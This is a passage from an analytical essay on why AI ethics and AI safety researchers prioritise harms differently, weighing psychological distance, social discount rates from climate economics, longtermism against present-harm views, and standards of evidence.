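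Experiments are a better test than correlations, because people who care about a problem may come to feel closer to it. Van Valkengoed's team examined 30 experiments that tried to make climate change feel closer, and Grist reports that more than 80% found no evidence that this increased support for policies, donations or greener behaviour. Ben Newell, a psychologist who took part in the multilab replication, concludes in UNSW's *Most people already think climate change is 'here and now'* that it is time to stop treating distance as an obstacle to action. That may go slightly too far, because counting failures gives small, inconclusive experiments as much weight as large ones, and several small experiments could all miss a modest effect.

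A much larger experiment found that making climate change feel closer did increase belief in it. *Addressing climate change with behavioral science* (Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues, 2024) tested 11 ways of persuading people, on 59,440 participants in 63 countries, and this one raised belief the most, by 2.3 points on a 100-point scale. The measure of belief included agreement that climate change is a serious threat to humanity, so it is fairly close to the kind of concern at issue with AI. Average belief was already about 86, which left little room to rise, but the approach also worked on people who started out sceptical.

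Participants could then plant real trees by doing a tedious task with numbers, and those given an exercise meant to make climate change feel closer appeared to plant fewer. This may reflect patience more than concern, because the persuasive exercises that lowered tree planting also took the longest. But after the team adjusted for time spent, some of the negative effects remained, and the exercise meant to make climate change feel closer was not among those that increased planting.

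*Enhancing climate resilience with proximal cues in personalized climate disaster preparedness messaging* interprets the same experiment as evidence for reducing distance, noting that the most effective way of raising support for policies, writing a letter to a member of a future generation, also reduces a kind of social distance. That's a reasonable reading of the direction of the effect, but the letter raised support by 2.6 points out of 100, and writing one involves moral reflection as well as closeness. If shifts like these are a guide, distance might slightly change an AI researcher's priorities, but it would not turn a critic of the 2023 extinction statement into a signatory.

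### Distance may change the reasons and leave the average alone

Averages could also hide some effects of distance. Brügger, Morton and Dessai (2016) pointed out that construal level theory predicts that distance changes which considerations people use to decide, not that nearer dangers motivate them more. In two experiments for *"Proximising" climate change reconsidered*, they varied how distant climate change seemed. Scepticism had more influence on people's judgements when they thought about climate change as distant, and fear had more when they thought about it as close.

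Applied to AI, this would be a subtler kind of distance effect. Two researchers might be equally frightened by the idea of an AI catastrophe but disagree about the evidence for it. They should rank the risk differently if the catastrophe seems remote, but more similarly if it seems close, because their rankings would then depend more on their shared fear. Average concern across the field might not change, but researchers would be more divided over remote harms than near ones, and the division would depend on what evidence they accept.

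The psychological distance explanation is attractive but has little support. Brügger's team found the predicted pattern for fear when they used the fear that participants reported, but not when they tried to induce fear. People who report more fear differ from other people in many ways, any of which might explain the pattern. The team also did not study climate scientists' judgements of their own field.

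### Dates and horizons in AI surveys

Menon and Zhang ran the closest thing to a distance experiment on AI. They told Americans that AI capable of threatening jobs would arrive in 2026, 2030 or 2060, and found little difference in concern between the groups. The dates were up to 34 years apart, a far larger gap than the one between tomorrow and next year, so a simple version of the distance explanation predicts that the people given 2060 would have worried noticeably less.

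Participants might not have believed the date. Someone who reads that AI will threaten jobs in 2060 may think it will happen much sooner, in which case the three groups were all picturing roughly the same future. A later date could also have made some people in each group more worried and others less, as the formula for $C$ allows. Comparing the spread of answers as well as the averages would help to detect that. Because losing a job is a personal, easily imagined harm, the result is little evidence about extinction, and it is no direct evidence about experts.

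The World Economic Forum surveys experts from business, government, academia and elsewhere for its annual *Global Risks Report*. In the 2025 edition, they ranked the adverse outcomes of AI 31st in severity over the next two years and 6th over the next ten. In the 2026 edition, the ranks were 30th and 5th. This gap may look like a distance effect, since experts rank AI much higher when they consider the longer period.

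But the two-year and ten-year questions differ in more than distance. Over ten years AI will probably become more capable and more widely used, so an unbiased expert could rate it a minor risk for two years and a major one for ten. The ranking can't distinguish that expert from one who finds distant dangers more alarming because they are distant. Ranks are also relative, so AI would move up the ten-year list if experts only expected some other risks to fade. If anything, the result goes against the idea that people neglect AI risk because it is far off, but experts could neglect it somewhat and still rank it higher for ten years if they expected the risk to grow enough.

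To tell these apart, the Forum would have to hold the forecast fixed. It could describe the same AI failure to every expert, equally severe and caused by the same system, but tell half that it happens in two years and half that it happens in ten. Any difference between the two groups' answers would then be due to the date rather than their expectations of how AI will develop. Even this test would not separate psychological distance from ordinary discounting, since an expert may care less about later harms on principle.

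### The missing experiment on AI researchers

No published experiment appears to have changed how distant an AI harm feels to AI researchers and then measured their priorities. Every result above comes from students, the general public or, in the Forum's case, a broad panel of experts who mostly don't study AI.

A direct test would vary only where a catastrophe begins, as in the experiment proposed earlier. The replication and the dispute about it suggest how to do this well. After making their judgements, the participating researchers should report how remote the catastrophe felt, so that nobody has to infer it from other people's answers. They should also describe the event in their own words, and raters who don't know which version each researcher saw should score the descriptions for abstraction. Using descriptions avoids a questionnaire on which the abstract answers sound nicer.

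To measure priorities, a study would have to make researchers trade one harm off against the other. For example, each researcher could divide $100 million between preventing wrongful benefit decisions and preventing the catastrophe. By the formula above, the study would need about 785 researchers to detect an effect of 0.2 and about 2,200 to detect one of 0.12, the corrected figure for time. It would need fewer if each researcher saw several scenarios, some near and some far, but participants might then guess its purpose.

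Suppose the experiment finds something. How much of the split would it explain? Let $m$ be how much the experiment changes felt distance, and $y$ how much money moves as a result. Let $G$ be the existing difference in felt distance between AI ethics and AI safety researchers, and $M$ the difference in how they divide the money. The share of the disagreement that felt distance could account for is then

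$$\text{share} = \frac{(y/m) \times G}{M}$$

In an invented example, the distant version feels one point further away on a seven-point scale and moves $2 million from the catastrophe to present harms. Ethics researchers feel that the catastrophe is three points further away than safety researchers do, and give it $40 million less. Three points of distance would then account for $6 million of the $40 million difference, or 15%. This assumes that each extra point of distance has the same effect and that location affects the money only through felt distance. It also assumes that the three-point difference shaped the researchers' priorities rather than resulting from them.

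## Do experts discount the future differently?

An expert can give a later harm less weight on principle, whether or not it feels remote. The date weight $t$ represents this in the model $W = p \times s \times t \times v$. Expert D put present harms first only because D's date weight for the catastrophe was 0.1. Economists and philosophers have long argued about how large such a weight should be, mostly when discussing climate change, and surveys have asked specialists for their figures. Because these specialists study discounting rather than AI, their answers show what informed people consider reasonable but are only indirect evidence of what AI researchers might think.

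### Impatience about one's own rewards

To discount something is to count it for less because it comes later. People do this with their own money and pleasures, and economists describe their impatience with two main formulas. An exponential discounter marks a reward down by the same percentage for every month of waiting. A hyperbolic discounter marks it down steeply at first and more gently after that. For a reward of size $A$ after a wait of $T$, the present values are

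$$\text{exponential: } \frac{A}{(1+r)^T} \qquad\qquad \text{hyperbolic: } \frac{A}{1+kT}$$

where $r$ and $k$ measure how impatient the person is.

Suppose a hyperbolic discounter with $k = 0.25$ a month can choose between $100 today and $120 in a month. The $120 is worth 120/1.25 = $96 to them now, so they take the $100. If both payments come a year later, the $100 is worth 100/4 = $25 now and the $120 is worth 120/4.25, or about $28, so they plan to wait for the larger sum. When the year is up, they will change their minds and take the $100, which economists call a preference reversal. An exponential discounter who marks money down by 25% a month also takes the $100 today, but never switches, because an extra year shrinks the value of both payments in the same proportion.

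These formulas describe how people behave, but they don't settle how a society ought to treat people who will live later. Someone who has never managed to save for retirement can still believe that a child born in 2090 matters as much as one born today. Governments need a considered answer to that question because they make decisions about dams, nuclear waste and emissions whose effects outlast everyone who votes on them. They usually express their answer as a social discount rate, the yearly rate at which public decisions mark down future costs and benefits.

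### The Ramsey rule

Most economists who discuss this rate start from an equation that goes back to the Cambridge mathematician Frank Ramsey, who published the idea in 1928:

$$r = \delta + \eta g$$

- $\delta$ (delta) is pure time preference, which marks down future welfare only because it is later. At 1% a year, a good life a century from now counts for 37% of an equally good one today.
- $g$ is the yearly growth of consumption per person, meaning how fast people get richer.
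- $\eta$ (eta) measures how quickly an extra dollar loses its value as people get richer. If $\eta$ is 1, a dollar does half as much good for someone twice as rich. If $\eta$ is 2, it does a quarter as much.
- $r$ is the resulting discount rate for money, or more exactly for consumption.

The rule therefore combines two reasons for spending less on the future, which are that it is later and that the people living then will probably be richer and need the money less. In *Discounting for climate change*, Greaves separates these reasons by distinguishing a discount on well-being from a discount on consumption. A person can reject the first discount and accept the second. With $\delta = 0$, $\eta = 1$ and growth of 2%, for example, this person discounts money at 2% a year but gives every generation's welfare the same weight.

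### Stern, Nordhaus and a century of warming

In 2006 the economist Nicholas Stern published a review of climate change for the British government that called for immediate, deep cuts in emissions. Most economic models had recommended modest cuts at first and larger ones later. Weitzman (2007), in *A Review of The Stern Review on the Economics of Climate Change*, traced the difference mainly to the discount rate. Stern used a pure time preference of 0.1%, an $\eta$ of 1 and growth of 1.3%, which give a rate of 1.4%. His best-known critic, William Nordhaus of Yale, used a long-run rate of 4.5%.

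The difference of three percentage points compounds over a hundred years. To prevent $1 trillion of damage a century from now, it is worth spending up to about $249 billion today at Stern's rate and about $12 billion at Nordhaus's. Weitzman thought most economists would accept a value of 2 for each of the three inputs, which gives a rate of 6%. He then asked whether it was worth giving up 1% of national income now to avoid losing 5% of it in a century. The benefit was 4.5 times the cost with Stern's inputs and about a tenth of the cost with inputs of 2.

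Stern argued for a tiny $\delta$ on ethical grounds. He held that all generations deserve equal treatment, and he set the rate at 0.1% rather than zero only because humanity might die out for some unrelated reason. Nordhaus (2006), in *The "Stern Review" on the Economics of Climate Change*, replied that discounting assumptions should fit the returns on capital and the amounts people save. He calculated that a world that followed Stern's assumptions consistently would have to cut consumption by about 14% to save more. The beneficiaries would be much richer than the people making the sacrifice. On Stern's projections, average consumption would rise from $7,600 a year to $94,000 by 2200, and severe warming would reduce the 2200 figure to about $81,000.

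Nordhaus also tested different discounting assumptions in his climate model. In the standard version, with a pure time preference that began at 3%, the best carbon price for 2005 was about $17 a ton. Changing only that input to 0.1% raised the price to $159. When he kept the 0.1% but raised $\eta$ to 2.25, so that the model again matched market returns, the price fell to just under $20. A person can therefore give almost equal weight to all generations and still favour a gradual policy, if they also think the poor should not sacrifice much for the rich.

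Stern (2014), in *Ethics, Equity and the Economics of Climate Change Paper 2*, answered that many discussions of discounting contained serious errors, partly because they paid too little attention to how large the damage might be. Under the Ramsey rule, damage large enough to leave later generations poorer would make $g$ negative, and the discount rate could fall below zero. Weitzman doubted Stern's low rate but thought a different argument might justify some of the same conclusions: spending to cut emissions could be worthwhile as insurance against a small chance of ruin. People who argue for work on AI catastrophe often reason this way, and for them the probability of catastrophe matters more than the discount rate.

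### What discounting experts recommend

Neither of the two famous rates was typical. For *Discounting disentangled* (2018), Drupp, Freeman and colleagues wrote in 2014 to 627 people who had published on discounting in leading economics journals. They asked what rate an international organisation should use for public projects with effects more than a century ahead. More than 200 replied, and 185 of them gave numbers.

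The recommended rates ranged from 0 to 10%, with a mean of 2.27% and a median of 2%. Each expert also gave the lowest and highest rates they would be comfortable recommending. That range included 2% for 77% of the experts, Stern's 1.4% for 58%, and Nordhaus's 4.5% for 31%.

The experts agreed much less about pure time preference. The most common answer was zero, and 38% gave a figure between 0 and 0.1%, close to Stern's. But the median was 0.5%, the mean was 1.10% and the highest answer was 8%. A rate of zero gives welfare a hundred years from now the same weight as welfare today, while a rate of 8% gives it about 1/2,200 of that weight. Drupp and colleagues could not confirm the broad consensus for a rate at or near zero that the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change had reported.

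An expert's ethical starting point, their view of pure time preference ($\delta$), also only weakly predicted the discount rate they recommended. Under the Ramsey rule, raising $\delta$ by one point raises the discount rate by one point if nothing else changes. In the survey, experts whose $\delta$ was one point higher recommended a rate only about a third of a point higher. Only 36 recommended exactly the rate that their own inputs implied, and on average the rule gave a rate 1.2 points higher than the one they chose. Many explained why in their comments. Some thought that uncertainty about growth called for a lower rate. Others expected clean air and other natural goods to become scarcer, and so more valuable, as people grew richer.

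### Philosophers who reach the same policy

Nesje, Drupp and colleagues (2023), in *Philosophers and economists agree on climate policy paths but for different reasons*, put the same questions to philosophers who had worked on discounting. The philosophers' mean recommended rate was also 2.27%, but their inputs differed. Their median pure time preference was 0.075%, against 0.5% for the economists, so they gave later generations more nearly equal weight. Their median $\eta$ was 1.25, against the economists' 1, so they gave less weight to benefits for richer people.

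These differences pull the discount rate in opposite directions. If growth is 1.7% a year, the average forecast in the economists' survey, the medians give

$$\begin{aligned}\text{philosophers: } & 0.075 + 1.25 \times 1.7 = 2.2\% \\ \text{economists: } & 0.5 + 1 \times 1.7 = 2.2\%\end{aligned}$$

Nesje and colleagues put both pairs of medians into an updated version of Nordhaus's climate model, in which growth varies over time, and the differences still nearly cancelled out. The estimated damage from a ton of carbon dioxide emitted in 2020 was $219 with the philosophers' values and $227 with the economists'. In both cases, the best policy held warming to about 1.4°C by the end of the century.

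The evidence from philosophers is thin. University of Copenhagen's *Philosophers agree with economists on climate action* reports that 91% of philosophers are comfortable with a 2% rate, but that is ten people out of eleven. The researchers identified 46 philosophers, of whom 29 took part and only 15 gave any numbers. None of them held the median combination of values. Many of those who declined to give numbers disliked the method itself. They preferred to talk about the rights of future people or duties not to harm them, and they could have very different views on climate policy. One participant thought that time had no moral significance in itself, while another thought it acceptable to favour people "nearer and dearer to us". The finding is better read as a demonstration that different values can lead to the same policy than as a measure of what philosophers think.

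Conversely, two people could both choose $\delta = 0$ and $\eta = 2$ and still recommend opposite policies. If one expects growth of 2% a year, the rule gives them a discount rate of 4%. If the other expects climate damage to shrink the economy by 1% a year, their rate is −2%, and a loss to later generations counts for more than the same loss today. They agree about ethics but disagree about future growth. The same could be true of an AI ethics researcher and an AI safety researcher who rank harms differently.

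### How much of the AI split could discounting explain?

Discounting can only explain the split if plausible rates, applied over plausible periods, make a large difference. The natural comparison is with disagreement over probability. Concerned and sceptical forecasters have put the probability of an AI catastrophe at 20% and 0.12% respectively, a 167-fold gap. If an expert discounts at a yearly rate $r$, the time it takes to produce a gap of that size is

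$$T = \frac{\ln 167}{\ln(1+r)}$$

This compares two experts who agree on the probability, date and size of the harm. One doesn't discount and the other discounts at rate $r$, so discounting has the largest effect it could have at that rate.

| Yearly rate | Where the rate comes from | Weight left after 20 years | Years needed for a 167-fold gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | Stern's pure time preference | 98% | 5,119 |
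| 0.5% | economists' median pure time preference | 91% | 1,026 |
| 2% | economists' median recommended rate | 67% | 258 |
| 4.5% | Nordhaus's long-run rate | 41% | 116 |
| 10% | highest rate any economist recommended | 15% | 54 |

At a discount rate of 2% a year, a catastrophe 20 years away keeps about 67% of its weight. An expert who discounts at that rate should be about two-thirds as concerned as one who doesn't discount, which is a small difference compared with a 167-fold one. Disagreement over the date doesn't add much either. If two experts both discount at 2%, but one expects the catastrophe in 10 years and the other in 50, the weights they give it differ by a factor of 2.2.

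A gap smaller than 167-fold can change a ranking. In the earlier example with invented numbers, the catastrophe outscored the wrongly stopped benefits by 50 to 10, so reducing the catastrophe's score fivefold would have made them equal. But even that takes 81 years at a 2% discount rate. Expert D's date weight of 0.1 looks rather extreme by comparison. For a harm 20 years away, it implies a discount rate of about 12% a year, higher than any of the economists recommended. Discounting could still change the ranking for someone who already finds the two harms nearly equal, but most of the public argument has not been between such people.

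Private impatience might have a stronger effect than any discount rate chosen after reflection. The person who preferred $100 today to $120 next month would give a reward 20 years away only 1.6% of its full value. If experts judged AI harms that way, a catastrophe in the 2040s would hardly matter to them. However, that preference concerns small sums of one's own money, and it would be strange to apply the same discount to other people's lives. An expert who did would also have to care very little about climate change or their own pension. And because hyperbolic discounters reverse their preferences, such experts should become more worried as the expected date approached, even if their forecast never changed.

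### Dollars and deaths

The 2% rate is probably too high for this purpose anyway. Drupp and colleagues asked about sums of money, and much of the rate economists recommend for money comes from the growth term $\eta g$. That term discounts a future dollar because people are expected to be richer and so benefit less from it. People in 2046 may well be richer than people today, but it doesn't follow that their deaths would matter less.

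Doing the calculation in money gives much the same result. As people grow richer, they are willing to pay more to avoid a given risk of death. If that amount grows at $\eta g$ a year, it exactly offsets the growth term, leaving only $\delta$. Economists who expect natural goods to become scarcer make a similar argument for discounting them at a lower rate, and those who raised it in the survey recommended rates almost a percentage point lower.

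Discounting only for pure time preference, at the median rate of 0.5% a year, leaves a loss of life 20 years from now with 91% of its weight. The discount would take about 1,026 years to match the gap between forecasts. An AI critic who used this rate would have almost no reason to rank a catastrophe in the 2040s lower because of its date.

Even 0.5% may overstate how much experts discount welfare only because it comes later, since discount rates can also include the risk of catastrophe. Stern's 0.1% was an allowance for extinction, and an economist quoted by Nesje and colleagues suggested about 0.2% for catastrophic risk. By this method, someone who thinks AI poses a steady extinction risk of 0.3% a year, or about 20% over 75 years, would have a higher discount rate than a sceptic. That person has reason to discount benefits that nobody may be alive to enjoy, but the likelihood of extinction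 is no reason to discount the harm of extinction itself.

### Harms centuries away, and losses that last for centuries

The discount rate becomes important over very long periods. Nordhaus imagined a 10% chance that a quirk of the climate would reduce world output by 0.01% every year from 2200 onwards. He calculated that removing this risk would be worth 0.0002% of current income at conventional rates, but almost 2%, or about $1 trillion, at Stern's rate. If the quirk began in 2400 instead, the conventional figure would fall to 0.0000003%, while the figure at Stern's rate would barely change. Nordhaus considered this a reason to distrust near-zero rates, because they let guesses about the remote future govern decisions today.

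An expert who expects dangerous AI in 300 years could therefore dismiss it at a 2% discount rate, which leaves the harm with 0.26% of its weight. At 0.5%, it would keep 22%. But this expert disagrees with most AI safety researchers mainly about when dangerous AI will arrive, and the discount rate only turns that disagreement into a lower priority.

Discounting matters more for people who think that extinction is bad largely because of the generations who would never live. For them, the loss continues long after the event. Suppose that humanity would otherwise have survived for a million years, with the same number of equally happy people each year. Without discounting, the loss from extinction is a million years of human life. With a pure time preference of $\delta$, it is close to $1/\delta$ years, which is 1,000 years at 0.1% and 200 years at 0.5%. The undiscounted loss is 5,000 times the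 loss at 0.5%, a far larger gap than the one between the forecasts. In the model, this disagreement about time would appear in the size of the harm, $s$.

The Ramsey rule can't settle it. Greaves points out that the standard framework takes the number of future people as given and addresses only how to share consumption among them. Extinction changes that number. Before adding up the lives that would be lost, a person must decide whether it is a loss if someone never comes to exist, which is a moral question that can't be resolved by choosing a discount rate. Someone who counts only the roughly eight billion people now alive would not reach the million-year figure, and their discount rate would again make little difference for a catastrophe in 20 years.

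## Do experts differ over whose harm matters most?

Two experts could agree on every fact about AI and discount the future at the same rate, yet rank AI's harms differently because they disagree about whose harm matters most. In the model, they would give different values to $v$, the weight for who suffers, or to $s$, the size of an extinction, if only one of them counts the generations who would never be born.

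Longtermism, the moral view most often associated with AI safety, gives great weight to how present actions affect the distant future. Prominent critics in AI ethics give priority to people whom AI systems are wronging now. Both sides have written at length about their reasons, but the best experiments on such judgments tested the general public and 71 people committed to preventing extinction.

### The case for future people

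Greaves and MacAskill (2021) argue in *The Case for Strong Longtermism* that the most important feature of our actions today is their effect on the far future, meaning roughly a century from now onward. The moral premise, as Greaves, MacAskill and Thornley state it in *The Moral Case for Long-Term Thinking*, is that the moral importance of an event does not depend on when it happens.

Greaves and MacAskill's most cautious estimate is that around a hundred trillion ($10^{14}$) people are still to come, assuming humanity stays on Earth and lasts about as long as a typical mammal species. Their main estimate, $10^{24}$, allows for space settlement and conscious digital beings. Even on the cautious estimate, lowering the chance of extinction by a millionth of one percentage point is worth $10^{14} \times 10^{-8}$, or a million lives.

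The philosopher Derek Parfit made the same point near the end of *Reasons and Persons* (1984) by comparing peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He thought the difference between the two wars was larger than the difference between peace and the first war, because only killing everyone would end human history and prevent all later generations from existing. He believed most people see the larger difference between peace and the war that kills 99%. They are right if only the number of deaths counts, since in a world of 8 billion people that war kills 7.92 billion and killing everyone adds only 80 million.

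### The case for people wronged now

Gebru and Torres (2024), in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, attack the moral outlook behind the race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches the full range of human abilities. TESCREAL is their acronym for longtermism and six related ideas, including transhumanism and effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with limited resources. They trace this outlook to "the Anglo-American eugenics tradition of the twentieth century" and argue that its racism, ableism and other prejudices persist among people building AGI. They write that the resulting systems "harm marginalized groups and centralize power" and that developers use the language of safety "to evade accountability". They want researchers to instead build systems for defined tasks, for which they can develop safety protocols.

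An idea's origins don't show whether it is true, so this history can't refute longtermism. The charge about accountability is stronger because it doesn't depend on the history. Someone harmed by an unjust system has a claim against whoever built or used it. A benefits agency that wrongly cuts off poor families owes them their money. It can't pay that debt by funding research on extinction, however many future lives the research might save.

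The disagreement also concerns who gets a say. Roytburg and Miller describe AI ethics as concerned with whose values and interests a system's objective represents, and as favouring participatory design, in which people affected by a system help to shape it. They use "deferred justice" for the worry that fairness will have to wait until someone has dealt with speculative future risks. A longtermist could reply that future people are even more excluded, since they can't vote, sue or sign an open letter. That's true, but for the same reason they can't object to what others demand on their behalf.

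Torres, a former longtermist, objects most sharply to how longtermists rank the losses from extinction. Torres writes that, on their view, eight billion deaths would be bad, but "much worse would be the nonbirth of trillions and trillions of future people". Torres thinks this reasoning permits neglecting or even harming people alive today. Brennan, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, quotes the passage and replies that the real dispute is factual and the "philosophy doesn't really enter into it". Brennan argues that people who think AI might cause extinction within 30 years worry about AI, and people who don't will worry more about climate change.

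That goes too far, because what the agency owes the families doesn't depend on anyone's forecast. Brennan also describes a philosophical disagreement among effective altruists, some of whom accept the arguments about AI risk but deny that a larger population of worse-off people can be better than a smaller, happier one. But Brennan is right that a forecast of extinction within decades makes much of the philosophy unnecessary, as a calculation below shows.

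### How people compare extinction with near-extinction

Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, tested Parfit's guess about what most people think. They asked participants to rank three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of people, and one that kills everyone. The researchers used 80% instead of Parfit's 99% to make recovery more plausible. Participants who ranked the outcomes in the expected order then said which difference was greater, between no catastrophe and 80% dying or between 80% and everyone dying. The researchers counted anyone who chose the second difference as finding extinction uniquely bad.

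Other participants saw altered versions. In one, the catastrophe killed zebras, and in another it made people sterile without killing them. A third included a reminder that humanity could have a long future if anyone survived. In the last, survivors' descendants would have a very long future without war, crime or sadness.

| Version | British public | US public | Oxford students | People who put existential risk first |
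|---|---|---|---|---|
| People die, no prompt | 23% | 19% | 37% | 86% |
| Zebras die | 44% | 35% | not asked | not asked |
| People become sterile | 47% | 29% | not asked | not asked |
| Reminder of the long-term future | 50% | 39% | not asked | not asked |
| Wonderful future if anyone survives | 77% | 67% | 77% | 95% |

The figures give the share who found extinction uniquely bad. As Parfit predicted, most people did not, but the reminder doubled the share in both countries. This suggests that many people had not thought about later generations, though the reminder may also have led participants to guess which answer the researchers hoped for. Even with the reminder, half of the British participants and three-fifths of the Americans thought that the first 80% of deaths made the bigger difference.

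The promise of a wonderful future had the largest effect, and it works by changing what people expect the future to be like. Two experts with the same values could therefore disagree about how bad extinction would be if one expects AI to make the future happier and the other expects it to entrench inequality.

The last column comes closest here to expert evidence. Schubert and colleagues recruited these 71 people through an effective altruism newsletter and online groups about existential risk, and kept only those who named existential risk as their most important cause. People selected this way were likely to find extinction uniquely bad, and the study can't show whether that belief led them to the cause or came from working on it. The study also had no matching group of AI ethics researchers, so the gap between 86% and 23% doesn't measure how far apart the two research communities are.

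People can also think extinction terrible without making it their top priority. For *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) surveyed the public in the United States and China. The median American gave extinction a 5% chance this century but thought the chance would have to reach 30% before preventing it became society's top priority. Americans ranked it below healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order in a list of eight issues. Teaching some participants for 10 to 15 minutes to multiply an event's probability by its size made no difference to the priority they gave extinction. Ordinary people evidently don't rank harms by $p \times s$ alone. Coleman's team suspects that many care more about relieving present suffering than about safeguarding the future, but did not test this closely. Researchers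 who are used to working with probabilities may reason differently.

### Extinction within decades

People can worry about an AI catastrophe that might happen in the next few decades without accepting longtermism, because it would kill people who are alive now. Greaves and MacAskill give figures that help to show when counting future generations changes which spending ranks higher. They estimate that $1 billion of well-targeted spending on AI safety would prevent at least 1% of the catastrophes that would otherwise occur. They compare this with malaria bednets, which save a life for about $4,000, or 250,000 lives for $1 billion.

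If a catastrophe with probability $p$ would kill all 8 billion people now alive, $1 billion spent on AI safety saves on average

$$p \times 0.01 \times 8{,}000{,}000{,}000$$

of them. That beats the bednets once $p$ exceeds about 0.3%. The concerned and sceptical forecasters mentioned earlier, who put the probability at 20% and 0.12%, are on opposite sides of that line.

| Probability of catastrophe | Lives saved by AI safety, counting only people now alive | Lives saved by AI safety, counting 100 trillion future people | Lives saved by bednets |
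|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 16 million | 200 billion | 250,000 |
| 0.12% | 96,000 | 1.2 billion | 250,000 |

The concerned forecaster should fund AI safety whether or not future people count. The sceptic should buy bednets if only living people count, and fund AI safety if future people count too. So longtermism changes the ranking only for people who think catastrophe is unlikely. An AI safety researcher who puts the chance of catastrophe at 20% could reject longtermism and still have reason to do the same work.

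All this depends on the 1% figure, which is a guess. Greaves and MacAskill acknowledge that there is no hard quantitative evidence on the cost-effectiveness of AI safety work. If the money prevented only 0.01% of catastrophes, then even by the concerned forecaster's estimate, spending it on bednets would save more people alive today. The comparison also leaves out any special obligation to people whom AI has wronged.

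### Present harms with long futures

A researcher can also put present harms first while counting future people in full. In the earlier example with invented numbers, the wrongful benefit cuts scored 10 and the catastrophe scored 50. Suppose 10 is the harm done in one year, and the agency will use the software for six years unless somebody stops it. The cuts then total 60, which is more than 50, so they come first. Discounting the later years would lower that total and weaken the case for stopping the cuts.

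Some injustices could last far longer than six years. Greaves and MacAskill describe a dictator who uses an AI police force and army to make rebellion impossible, then hands power to an AI successor with the same goals. Someone campaigning against police surveillance today may be trying to prevent such a regime.

Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, argues that present harms could build up to an existential catastrophe. In this "accumulative" risk, smaller disruptions weaken society over time until a further shock makes it collapse permanently. The usual fear is of a "decisive" risk, a sudden catastrophe such as a superintelligent system seizing the world's resources.

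Kasirzadeh's example is set in 2040. Deepfakes have made rational public debate nearly impossible, automation has eliminated almost 40% of pre-2025 jobs, and surveillance has eroded trust in government. Then an AI-driven cyberattack takes down power grids on three continents. Markets crash, disinformation hampers the response, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

Most of the problems that make this society fragile are familiar subjects in AI ethics. Geoffrey Hinton told CNN in 2023 that his concerns "are different" from Gebru's, which he did not consider "existentially serious". If Kasirzadeh is right, Gebru's concerns may be existentially serious. Two researchers whose main aim is to prevent a collapse could then choose different work because they disagree about which route to catastrophe is more likely. One might study deceptive AI systems and the other surveillance.

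The scenario shows only that such a chain of events is conceivable, and Kasirzadeh gives no probability for it. Past civilisations have collapsed without ending humanity. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, which explains how a collapse could spread everywhere but not why survivors could never rebuild. Kasirzadeh also accepts that many social harms have no existential implications, so the two kinds of concern overlap only partly. Wrongful benefit cuts, for example, may never threaten civilisation, in which case people who care about justice would have a reason to work on them that people who care only about preventing collapse would lack.

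### Disagreements that better forecasts would not settle

Philosophers who hold a non-aggregative view think that tiny benefits to a great many people don't together outweigh a large loss to one person. By Greaves and MacAskill's most conservative figures, $1 billion of AI safety work would improve each person's chance of escaping catastrophe by one in 100,000. A family that has lost its income can reasonably ask why such a small benefit to each person should take priority over its loss.

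Greaves and MacAskill answer with the case of a Briton deciding whether to fight in the Second World War. His joining would hardly improve any other person's prospects, but he may still have a duty to fight because so much is at stake overall. They concede that none of their examples involves giving up the chance to save many identified people. Karri Heikkinen, in a working paper for the Global Priorities Institute at Oxford, argues that they have not shown non-aggregative views to be mistaken. The soldier's case also differs from that of the families, whose claim rests mainly on a debt owed to them by those who wronged them.

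People also disagree about very small chances of very large losses. Suppose one option saves a thousand people for certain, and another has a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving a quintillion (a billion billion). On average the gamble saves a thousand times as many people, but it will almost certainly save nobody. Greaves and MacAskill consider this one of the most likely ways for their argument to fail. They think a one-in-100,000 chance is large enough for a society to act on, since cyclists sensibly wear helmets against risks of one in a million. They are less sure about a single donor whose $10,000 might change the risk by one in ten billion. Even an AI safety researcher who thinks catastrophe is quite likely faces a version of this problem, because the chance that one person's work prevents it may be tiny.

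The hardest of these questions is probably how much to value people who may never exist. On a person-affecting view, an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for somebody, and the people whose births extinction prevents never exist to be worse off. Parfit thought it equally defensible to claim or to deny that being brought into existence benefits a person.

Greaves and MacAskill argue that AI would matter enormously even on most person-affecting views, because a future under a bad AI regime could contain vast numbers of people whose lives might have gone better. Mogensen, in *Staking Our Future*, doubts that this is enough to create a duty. Any policy that changes the course of history also changes who meets whom, and therefore who is born. The people living under the bad regime would not have existed in the better future, so it is hard to say that anyone made them worse off. Greaves and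 MacAskill reply that this reasoning would also cast doubt on any duty to fight climate change, which they think plainly exists. Someone could accept their reply and still think that never being born harms nobody. They might oppose a lasting AI tyranny as strongly as any longtermist, but think extinction is bad mainly because eight billion people would die.

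## Do experts demand different kinds of evidence?

In the earlier example with invented numbers, Expert F put the present harm first because F counts only documented harms. Real experts disagree about whether that is sensible. Some want to see harm before they support costly restrictions on AI, while others think theory, trends and laboratory results can be enough. They have written at length to defend their own standards, but there appears to be no published survey of how much evidence AI ethics and AI safety researchers require.

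### How the cost of a mistake sets the standard

Rudner (1953) argued in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* that evidence never completely verifies a hypothesis, so a scientist has to decide when the evidence is strong enough. He thought that decision depends on how bad a mistake would be. Someone checking that a drug doesn't contain a lethal dose of a toxic ingredient should demand far more certainty than someone checking a batch of belt buckles for defects. Rudner also wondered how high a probability the Manhattan Project scientists had required before accepting that the first atomic bomb would not start an uncontrollable chain reaction.

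Philosophers call the danger of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis inductive risk. Henschen credits the phrase to Carl Hempel in *How Strong Is the Argument From Inductive Risk*. In a 2000 article, the philosopher Heather Douglas argued that scientists run this risk well before they reach a conclusion. One of her examples was research on whether dioxin causes cancer, in which pathologists disagreed about which slides of rat livers showed tumours. Counting the doubtful slides as tumours raises the chance of needless regulation, while leaving them out raises the chance that people stay exposed to a poison. In a 2009 book quoted in *Inductive Risk*, Douglas wrote that scientists should weigh the consequences of error and "set burdens of proof accordingly".

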